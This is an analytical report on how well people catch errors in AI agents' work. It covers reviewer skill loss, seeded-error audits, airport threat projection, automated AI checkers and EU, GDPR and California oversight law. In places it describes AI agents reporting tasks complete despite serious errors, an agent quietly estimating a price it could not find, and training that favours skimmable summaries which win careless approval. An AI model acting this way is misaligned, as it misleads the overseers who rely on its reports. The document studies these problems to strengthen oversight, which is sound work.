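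Before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be small or large. If about the same share of patients had adenomas in both periods, doctors became roughly a fifth less likely to find one.

That assumption is the study's main weakness. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI tool, so something else may have changed when it arrived. The later patients may have been healthier. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), and tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for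 the tool to mark something and searched less actively without it, a habit they might be able to reverse quickly.

**Failure to learn.** *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior software developers wrote code using a Python library they did not know. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help, and the AI group averaged 50% while the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), which is close to what a reviewer does. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

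Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study, but it doesn't measure loss of skill, because the developers had no skill in the library to lose. The quiz came straight after the task, so it does not show what they would know after months of use. They also used a chat assistant for a short exercise. With an agent that does the whole task, people might learn even less, or might spend the time they save on learning something more useful.

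How developers used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Those who mostly delegated the coding or debugging scored below 40%, while those who asked for explanations or checked their own understanding scored 65% or more. The groups were small and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. A study of nearly a thousand school students in Turkey found a similar pattern. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary AI chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it than students who had practised without AI. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

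The colonoscopy study and the coding experiment make it plausible that reviewers lose skill, or never gain it, but neither tested people on reviewing an agent's work over months or showed how far a catch rate would fall. The effect of a moderate loss also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If the invoice company's catch rate fell from 80% to 60% over four years and the agent stayed wrong 10% of the time, the escaped error rate would double from 2% to 4%. If the agent's error rate instead halved every year, the escaped error rate would fall to 0.25% despite the worse reviewers.

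Staff turnover can worsen the loss of skill. Tate and Yang found burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among expert reviewers in the organisations they spoke with. When an expert leaves, a junior colleague who trusts AI more may take over and sign documents off faster. The organisation would then see a shorter queue and lower costs, and might think it had solved its capacity problem. Tate and Yang also ask where the next expert reviewers will come from if organisations stop hiring juniors.

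### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine these concerns into a general argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent, people need to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it. They maintain these abilities by using them. When an agent does most of the work, people have fewer occasions to look for evidence or compare approaches, so the abilities weaken. As the agent becomes more capable, it also does more per minute, which makes it harder to follow.

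They add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often train and evaluate models using signs of user satisfaction, such as approvals. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These are even easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of approvals is an even worse guide to quality. This happens whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether the work was right, even if no one at the company intends it.

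The weakest part of the argument is the claim that overseeing AI causes people to lose skill. The studies of skill loss mostly concern people who let AI do a task, and do not compare people who check its work carefully with people who don't. An accountant who compares every entry with the original invoice still practises part of the job. Mitchell and colleagues would probably reply that few people check so carefully for long, but then the loss comes from delegating work without checking it carefully. More thorough review might therefore preserve skills that employees would lose with shallow review.

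Some of their other evidence is also indirect. They cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions, but brain activity during a task that a tool makes easier does not measure lasting ability. They describe the training loop as a possibility and report no case in which a developer has observed all of its steps.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as a complex plan unfolds. They also expect agents to change too fast for people to keep up. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but developers might still adapt by finding a way to supervise agents without authorising every action, and Anthropic's usage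 data give some reason to think they have.

### Less checking, or different checking

People have good reason to check an agent less when it makes fewer errors, as Lijo's model of checking implies. An organisation that never reduced its review as its agents improved would waste time that could go to riskier work.

On this reading, Anthropic's staff intervened less often because Claude needed less help. This is consistent with Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks, which doubled while interventions fell by 39%. It is also consistent with later figures for the most open-ended tasks, where Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

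Experienced users may also have changed how they supervise the agent, rather than supervising it less. A new user who approves each action can object before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user may let the agent run, watch it and step in when something looks wrong. This would explain why auto-approval and interruptions both increase with experience. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that a legal requirement to approve every action could slow people down without making them safer.

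Other data fit this account. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users also reject plans far more often than individual requests. A developer who corrects the agent's plan and then tests the result may prevent more damage than one who approves 200 commands in between. Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

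This reading is worth taking seriously, but the evidence for it has gaps. Interruptions may have risen because auto-approval rose. When an agent no longer pauses for permission, users can only correct it before it finishes by interrupting it. Interruptions could therefore increase even if users were noticing fewer mistakes overall.

Users also often interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If the same 32% share applies to experienced users, they interrupted to give context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more intervention even if their supervision stayed the same.

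An agent can ask the user about a decision it is unsure of, but it will not ask about an error it has not noticed. Such errors can get through even when the agent asks often and the user answers carefully.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts a session as successful if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A user who stops noticing mistakes also stops correcting them, so careless supervision raises the measured success rate unless the judging model detects those mistakes itself. Some of the rise in measured success is surely real, because Claude also improved a great deal on tests that no user supervised. But falling corrections and rising success are not independent evidence, because the definition of success includes an absence of corrections.

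Anthropic also warns that its findings may not apply outside software. A developer can run code to see if it works and often undo a change that fails. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Someone who lets an agent prepare a tax return and steps in only when something looks wrong may not learn of an error until the tax authority contacts them.

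### Telling the two readings apart

Reviewers may auto-approve more, correct less and spend less time on each review because the agent has improved and needs less checking, or because they have become careless. To tell which, an organisation needs someone other than the reviewers to measure how many errors remain after review.

Suppose the invoice company's reviewers corrected 80 of every 1,000 entries last year and only 30 this year. If they still catch 80% of errors, the agent now makes about 38 errors per 1,000 entries and reviewers miss about 8. If the agent still makes 100 errors, reviewers catch only 30% of them and miss 70. The reviewers' records would look the same in both cases. An independent auditor who rechecked 200 random entries after review would find, on average, one or two errors in the first case and 14 in the second.

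The truth could also lie in between. If the agent now makes 50 errors per 1,000 entries, the catch rate has fallen to 60%, but the escaped error rate is still 2%. A company that tolerates 2% is still within its limit, but it should find out why the catch rate fell. Reviewers who deliberately spent less time on each entry could spend more again if the agent got worse, but extra time would not restore the catch rate if they had forgotten how to code invoices.

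The trend in escaped errors is therefore the most useful single measure. If the rate stays level or falls as people check less, the reduction in checking was probably sound. If it rises above the organisation's tolerance, review has thinned too far. Anthropic's usage studies do not report this trend. They record what users approved, interrupted or corrected, which leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

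The auditor has to count errors by type and severity, since an average can hide a rare but serious one. The auditor also needs skills that have not faded as the reviewers' have. If everyone in the accounts department has spent three years approving the agent's entries, a colleague who rechecks them could miss the same errors and report no problems.

Even a good audit of finished work cannot show whether people could take over if the agent failed. That requires testing them without it, as the Polish study in effect did by looking at examinations done without AI. The invoice company's escaped error rate could fall for years because the agent kept improving, while its staff became slower and less accurate at coding invoices by hand. The company's books would not show this until an outage, or a change the agent could not handle, left people to do the work themselves.

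## How to keep checks working and find out whether they do

Without waiting for an outage or a complaint, an organisation can test whether its reviewers still catch errors. It can measure their catch rate by seeding the work with errors and counting how many they correct. It can also have somebody recheck approved work to measure how many errors escape.

### Estimating a catch rate

Suppose the invoice company plants 100 seeded errors and its reviewers correct 80. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but luck plays a part in any sample. For a catch rate d estimated from n seeded errors, the usual 95% margin of error is:

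margin = 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

Here the margin is 7.8 percentage points, so the true catch rate is probably between 72% and 88%. If the agent gets 10% of invoices wrong, between 1.2% and 2.8% of all invoices go into the books with an error, and the company still doesn't know whether it meets a tolerance of 2%. To cut the margin to 5 points, it needs 246 seeded errors, which would take almost six months at ten a week or five weeks at 50 a week.

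These numbers cover all reviewers and all kinds of error together. Each separate figure, such as one for a single reviewer, for wrong payments or for the last hour of the day, would need about as many seeded errors again. Small samples can still reveal serious failures. If a reviewer corrects only 10 of 40 seeded errors, their true catch rate is almost certainly below 40%.

Seeded errors don't measure false alarms, so the company also has to recheck some of the outputs that reviewers changed or sent back.

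### Rechecking approved work

In a blind re-audit, an auditor works out the right answer for a random sample of approved outputs without seeing what the reviewer decided. If the auditor knows that colleagues have approved every output in the sample, the audit isn't really blind, so the company should mix in some outputs that nobody has reviewed.

Audits need large samples because few errors survive review. If an auditor finds 4 errors in 200 approved invoices, the estimated error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. With 20 errors in 1,000 invoices, the range narrows to between 1.2% and 3.1%. Auditors also miss errors. An auditor who catches 80% of them would find only 20 out of 25, and the company can estimate this shortfall by planting known errors in the audit sample.

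An audit can also show whether reviewers catch the agent's own errors as often as they catch seeded ones. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the agent's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently seeded errors that the same reviewer misses. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer does equally well on both. If reviewers miss 20% of the seeded errors but an audit shows that they miss 32% of the agent's, the ratio is 1.6. A company that relied on seeded errors alone would then think its reviewers caught 80% of the agent's errors, when they actually caught 68%.

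### What override records show

Override records take no effort to collect, and they can show when review has failed completely. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who has approved 1,000 outputs without objection has approved about 100 errors, as many as would have got through with no reviewer.

A healthy number of overrides is weak evidence that reviewers are catching errors. A reviewer who catches 80 errors in 1,000 invoices overrides the agent 8% of the time, but so does one who objects to 80 invoices at random and catches about 8 errors. Review times are also ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay constant, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that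 people will change their behaviour to score well on the measure. For example, a reviewer who has to spend three minutes on each invoice can leave it open for that long without checking it.

### Projected threats in airport screening

Airports have long used seeded errors to test the people who screen baggage. Schwaninger and Wales say in *One year later* that the idea is older than airport security, and cite a 1964 discussion by Broadbent of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners who suspect a threat press a button and learn at once whether the software added it. If so, they check the bag again with the added image removed. In the European Union, screeners who score below a set threshold must have extra training.

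In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, the largest test of whether these scores are meaningful, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners and not luck. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Experts recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 projected threats per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last.

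The number rose because screeners' scores rose. When nearly all screeners detect around 90% of the projected threats, the remaining differences between them are hard to measure. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have begun to recognise images they had seen before, but the data don't show which. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

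They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, lower than their score on projected threats. The scores are therefore useful for comparing people or following a trend, but they overstate how many real threats screeners catch.

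Airports also project threats to keep screeners alert, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. Buser and colleagues did not compare screeners who worked with and without projected threats, so their study supports using projection for measurement but not for keeping screeners alert. Projection may even mislead a screener who presses the button, learns that the software added nothing, and wrongly concludes that the bag is safe. Reviewers could make the same mistake if a system told them immediately that a suspicious invoice was not a test.

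### When planted mistakes look unlike real ones

Some screeners say they recognise projected threats because the images look artificial. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 screeners examine 600 projected images from their airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, and screeners found these threats more easily. The researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the share of missed threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

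Easy surroundings distorted the scores far more. The software sometimes put a bomb in a nearly empty tray, whereas a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. The detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the images with little clutter. A company that tests its invoice checks with planted errors would make the same mistake if it planted them only on short, simple invoices, however realistic the errors were.

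Errors in an agent's work are harder to imitate than a bomb, because nobody has a full list of them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents are likely to make mistakes unlike human ones, and that reviewers may struggle to identify them. Employees who make up errors to test reviewers will tend to choose ones a colleague might make.

Reusing the agent's past errors, as Yin and colleagues recommend for bonus schemes, makes the seeded errors more realistic but creates another bias. A library of corrected errors contains only errors that somebody caught. If reviewers have never noticed a kind of error, no seeded error will test for it, and the measured catch rate will be too high. The library should therefore also include errors found through audits, complaints and failed payments. An early airport study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual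 Screener Performance*, likewise recommends a large library that represents the threats screeners need to find.

### Changing when and how people review

**Fewer and larger decisions.** An automated classifier like Anthropic's, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment, can spare people most of their approvals. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the classifier than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had earlier built a similar tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. With such a tool, a developer who once answered 100 requests a day would answer 10, and could spend ten times as long on each. If all the dangerous requests were among those 10, they would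 also make up ten times as large a share of what the developer reviews, which should make them harder to miss.

That benefit is plausible, but Vorwerck's article is a vendor's account of satisfied customers, and it does not measure whether people catch more errors in the decisions that remain. Some of those customers still check sensitive work step by step. For example, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto verifies every action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Larger decisions also take longer to review, and the agent has already acted by the time a person sees a finished batch of work. Larger decisions therefore suit work that people can undo.

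**Judgement before seeing the agent's answer.** In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring. On questions the AI got wrong, those who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than those who worked without them. When the AI gave a label without an explanation, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and online participants on 76%.

Recording an answer first may help people resist a wrong suggestion, but perhaps only if they are confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which one of 27 participants answered before seeing the AI's answer and the two answers differed. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that the participant switched to the AI's answer were 42% lower. This held after the researchers accounted for whether the participant or the AI was right,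 so confidence probably makes people more likely to keep wrong first answers as well as right ones. The analysis was exploratory, and confidence was not randomly assigned.

Doing the whole task first takes a long time, so a company could reserve this method for its riskiest work and a small random sample of the rest.

**Rotation.** European Union rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes an analysis of projected threats in which the detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, by about 2% at first and then faster. This supports limiting sessions, but does not show that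 20 minutes is the right limit or that it would suit document reviewers. Rotation also requires more trained reviewers, and each has to get back into the work after a switch.

**Unaided practice.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. No study has tested whether this preserves their ability to catch an agent's errors. The case for such practice rests on evidence, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, that people lose skills they stop using.

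Practice is more worthwhile when it also serves as measurement. Suppose the invoice company's reviewers code 50 random invoices a week by hand, without seeing the agent's codes for the same invoices. If an invoice takes six minutes to code and three to review, this takes two and a half hours a week more than reviewing them. The reviewers get practice and produce answers independent of the agent's, and each disagreement reveals an error by one or the other.

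### Displays that speed up checking

A better display seems like an easy way to improve review, because reviewers don't have to do anything more. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots as it works.

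The first study examined the existing display. Participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent at any point. Person and agent together failed in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

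For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks. Many participants who accepted wrong answers wrote that the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes a reasonable process easy to see while hiding a mistake within one step.

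The third study compared the original display with a new one that linked the checklist to the full record of the agent's actions. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

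The published figures imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The slightly higher accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The study had few participants, and the gain in speed could be due to chance because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the increase in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero.

The checklist may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers ticked off a requirement whenever the agent had recorded meeting it, even if the record was wrong. Reviewers then saw the agent's mistake again with a green tick beside it. In the emissions experiment, people did best when they could check a figure against the table beside it, which suggests that a display should put the original evidence next to the answer, rather than a neater version of the agent's account.

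### Automated reviewers as a first check

Organisations can also have another AI system review the agent's work before a person does. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no more errors than running it once, so the gain came from combining different systems.

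The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them, and none of the systems flagged this.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could be the main drawback. GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors but made 512 comments, and the 11 systems in the published ranking made 3,641 between them. Some comments surely pointed to real weaknesses that were already in the papers, but somebody would have to read an average of 364 comments per paper to find out which ones. An AI model also decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

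In three audits cited by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in AI-written medical notes. Fox and colleagues found that AI reviewers were little better than chance at spotting missing facts in clinical notes. When they had the AI check each note against a list of facts from the consultation, a single prompt flagged 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of complete notes. A more elaborate version flagged fewer complete notes (2.7%), but also fewer notes with a missing fact (24.6%). Both methods failed when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note.

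AI reviewers also object to good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often said correct code did not meet its requirements. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a study of manuscript reviews, concluded that current models can usefully suggest comments under human supervision but should not score papers, screen them or check figures.

An AI reviewer adds less if it misses the same errors as the agent. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a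 better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

Different models still often make the same mistakes. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A company that switches to another vendor's model for review should therefore measure how often the two models make the same errors instead of assuming they never do.

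*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, October 2026) tested automated checks that run before an agent acts, using six agents that updated simulated hospital records. Without the checks, 19.4% of attempts led to at least one serious error, such as recording a finding on the wrong side of the body. Eleven fixed rules reduced this to 16.7%, though that difference could be due to chance. Adding an AI checker to the rules reduced it to 13.2%, about a third lower than without checks.

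About two thirds of the actions the AI checkers blocked would have been harmless. These blocks did not noticeably reduce the agents' success, because the agents could revise a blocked action and try again, but in a hospital each block could also take up a person's time. When the researchers tried a more capable AI checker with two of the agents, it did no better. Many of the remaining errors came from misleading documents, such as a letter from another hospital that named the wrong side. The agents had usually read these documents and often cited them, so their statements looked well supported.

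**When a first check makes people careless.** Suppose the invoice agent is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers working alone catch 80% of its errors, so that 2% of invoices go out with errors. An automated check that catches 71% of the errors first would leave them in 2.9% of invoices. If reviewers still caught 80% of those, only 0.6% would escape. They will probably catch a smaller share, because the remaining errors are harder or because they trust the automated check. The combination is still better than reviewers alone if they catch more than 31% of what is left. With a check that removes only a third of the errors, as in the radiology simulation, they would have to catch about 70%, so a weak first check can easily do more harm than good if it makes reviewers less careful.

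Organisations should therefore plant errors before the automated check, to test the whole chain. This matters particularly at AI developers. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic read roughly 50 transcripts each week, which reach them only after automated filtering and AI summaries. Planting errors in those 50 would measure how well the readers catch problems, but not how many problems are lost before the transcripts reach them.

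### What is left for the person

Automated checks are most useful for errors that can be defined by a rule or found by comparing two texts. Reviewers should spend the time this saves on what the checks handle badly, starting with omissions, which gave the physicians in Biro's experiment no special trouble. They also need to judge whether a source is credible. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source and having a person confirm that a task is finished before the agent closes it. In their simulation, 55% of the serious errors arose when an agent reported that its task was complete.

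People also have to decide what counts as a right answer. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which changed the price. Participants disagreed about whether to use average, maximum or weekend prices, and some changed their goals once they saw the results. Checkers can't settle such questions by comparing the output with the instructions, because the instructions don't answer them.

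### Which remedies to try first

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they reduce errors that escape review. The order is a judgement, since no study has compared the remedies directly.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated first check | Direct tests with known errors, mostly in simulations | False alarms, missed omissions and a risk that people relax |
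| Judgement before seeing the agent's answer | Experiments on AI advice, but not on reviewing agents' work | Much of the time the agent saved |
| Rotation and breaks | Long-established evidence that attention falls, but mostly from other kinds of task | More trained reviewers and time lost in switching |
| Fewer and larger decisions | Indirect evidence from research on rare errors, and vendors' accounts | Longer reviews, and errors that people see only after the agent has acted |
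| Better displays | One small controlled test with no gain in errors caught; more promising results when the original evidence is on screen | Design work and misplaced confidence |
| Unaided practice | Evidence that skills fade, but no test of the remedy | Regular hours of work that the agent could do |

An organisation that tries one of the less proven remedies can test it by comparing the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch before and after the change. If the remedy raises the catch rate from 60% to 80%, about 80 seeded errors in each period give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 80%, the organisation would need about 1,100 in each period, which is more than most teams could plant.

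## Who is answerable when an error passes human review

The law rarely requires employers to test their reviewers, so most decide for themselves whether to do it. If a reviewer at the invoice company approves the agent's payment to the wrong supplier, the company still owes the right supplier the money. It may also have to answer to a regulator for the quality of its review, depending on what the agent was doing.

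### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The others serve purposes listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including policing, education, credit and employment. An employer's internal agent is most likely to qualify under employment, which includes systems intended to filter job applications, decide promotions or dismissals, assign tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance.

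The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It does not include coding invoices, writing software, diagnosing server faults or drafting reports, so many internal agents fall outside the Act's oversight duties. An agent can come within them if its purpose changes. If the invoice company also used its agent to score its accountants' performance, the agent would probably become high-risk, and the company might take on the duties of a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that a provider is generally whoever develops the technology or has it developed. An employer that built its own agent to sift CVs could therefore be one.

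Adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. It can help a provider show that the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which may qualify the system for an exemption unless it profiles people. The Act treats review as an obligation that comes with risky uses, whereas many organisations treat it as a reason to accept a less reliable agent.

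Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act set out the main duties. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 covers what deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must do. The table compares these duties with Ghanem's five proposed conditions for effective review.

| Condition for catching errors | What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems |
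|---|---|
| Competence to do the task | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training |
| Enough time | Deployers must give overseers the "necessary support", but the articles do not mention time |
| Access to the evidence | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and interpret its output |
| A judgement formed before seeing the AI's answer | Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias |
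| Authority to reject | Overseers must be able to override the output and stop the system |

The Act has strong provisions on authority but weak ones on the conditions that take the most working time. Being aware of automation bias also takes much less effort than working out an answer independently.

Deployers must also monitor how the system works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it on them. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article requires them to measure how many errors their overseers catch, though Article 15 of the Act requires providers to declare the system's accuracy. An employer could therefore know the agent's error rate without knowing how many errors get past its reviewers.

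The two articles come closest to a numerical standard in a rule for identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The rule sets the number of reviewers but not how well they must review, and a second reviewer adds little if both make the same mistakes.

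A regulator could still argue that a system is not "effectively overseen" if its overseers miss most errors. The Commission has not yet issued guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and could use those guidelines to ask for evidence. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components of products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer that replaces the model inside its agent might lose this exemption if the replacement counts as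 a significant change.

Every organisation that provides or uses AI systems at work, including ordinary internal agents, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the July 2026 regulation weakened this duty and states that they need not guarantee any particular level. A short course on checking AI output might satisfy the duty even if nobody tested whether staff caught more errors afterwards.

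### When human involvement changes the legal category

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, treats human involvement differently. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example where the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who suggests that organisations planning human oversight can learn from the GDPR.

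If a person takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. Employers therefore have a reason to add a reviewer, and regulators have to decide whether the reviewer's part is real. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that the review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test of whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

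Courts have applied this test to reviewers. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case about drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

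These rulings make it harder to avoid the law by appointing a reviewer who approves everything. But a reviewer who considers all the evidence and has full authority can still miss most of the errors. The test is whether the reviewer really took part in the decision, not how often they were right. It also would not apply to an agent that codes invoices or fixes a test server, because nobody's legal position depends on the result.

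### AI developers' use of their own models

Two sets of rules deal with AI developers more directly. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally and from models that circumvent oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.

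The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. The framework must explain how the developer judges whether its safeguards are adequate and how it uses outside assessors. A developer that counted human review among those safeguards would have to explain why it thought the review was adequate, but would not have to report a catch rate. The requirement also does not cover the ordinary bugs that engineers miss in an agent's code.

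Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for such models. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers large-scale dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Signatories assess and reduce these risks throughout a model's life, including during development, so the code covers some internal use. It treats the level of human oversight as something that can affect risk. Signatories also commit to outside evaluation in many cases, but the code does not require them to measure how many ordinary mistakes their reviewers catch.

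Catastrophic errors are hard to separate from ordinary ones at an AI developer. If an agent introduces a bug into a safety test and a reviewer misses it, the developer might wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe. To the reviewer, the bug would look like hundreds of harmless ones. A developer that measured its catch rate only for obviously dangerous changes could fail to notice that its reviewers miss bugs like this.

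### Deloitte's report on Australia's welfare system

Staff at the Australian branch of the consulting firm Deloitte used generative AI to help prepare a report for a client. They checked the output before delivering the report, but their review missed errors. The tools that caused the known errors worked more like chat assistants than agents, but the firm relied on human review in the same way as organisations that use agents.

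Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The final report was dated 4 July 2025. In a letter to the Department of Finance that September, Deloitte (2025) explained how it had used AI. With DEWR's consent, it had analysed the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT. At the end of the project, staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's own tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. For the citations, they gave the AI a full list of sources and their own drafts.

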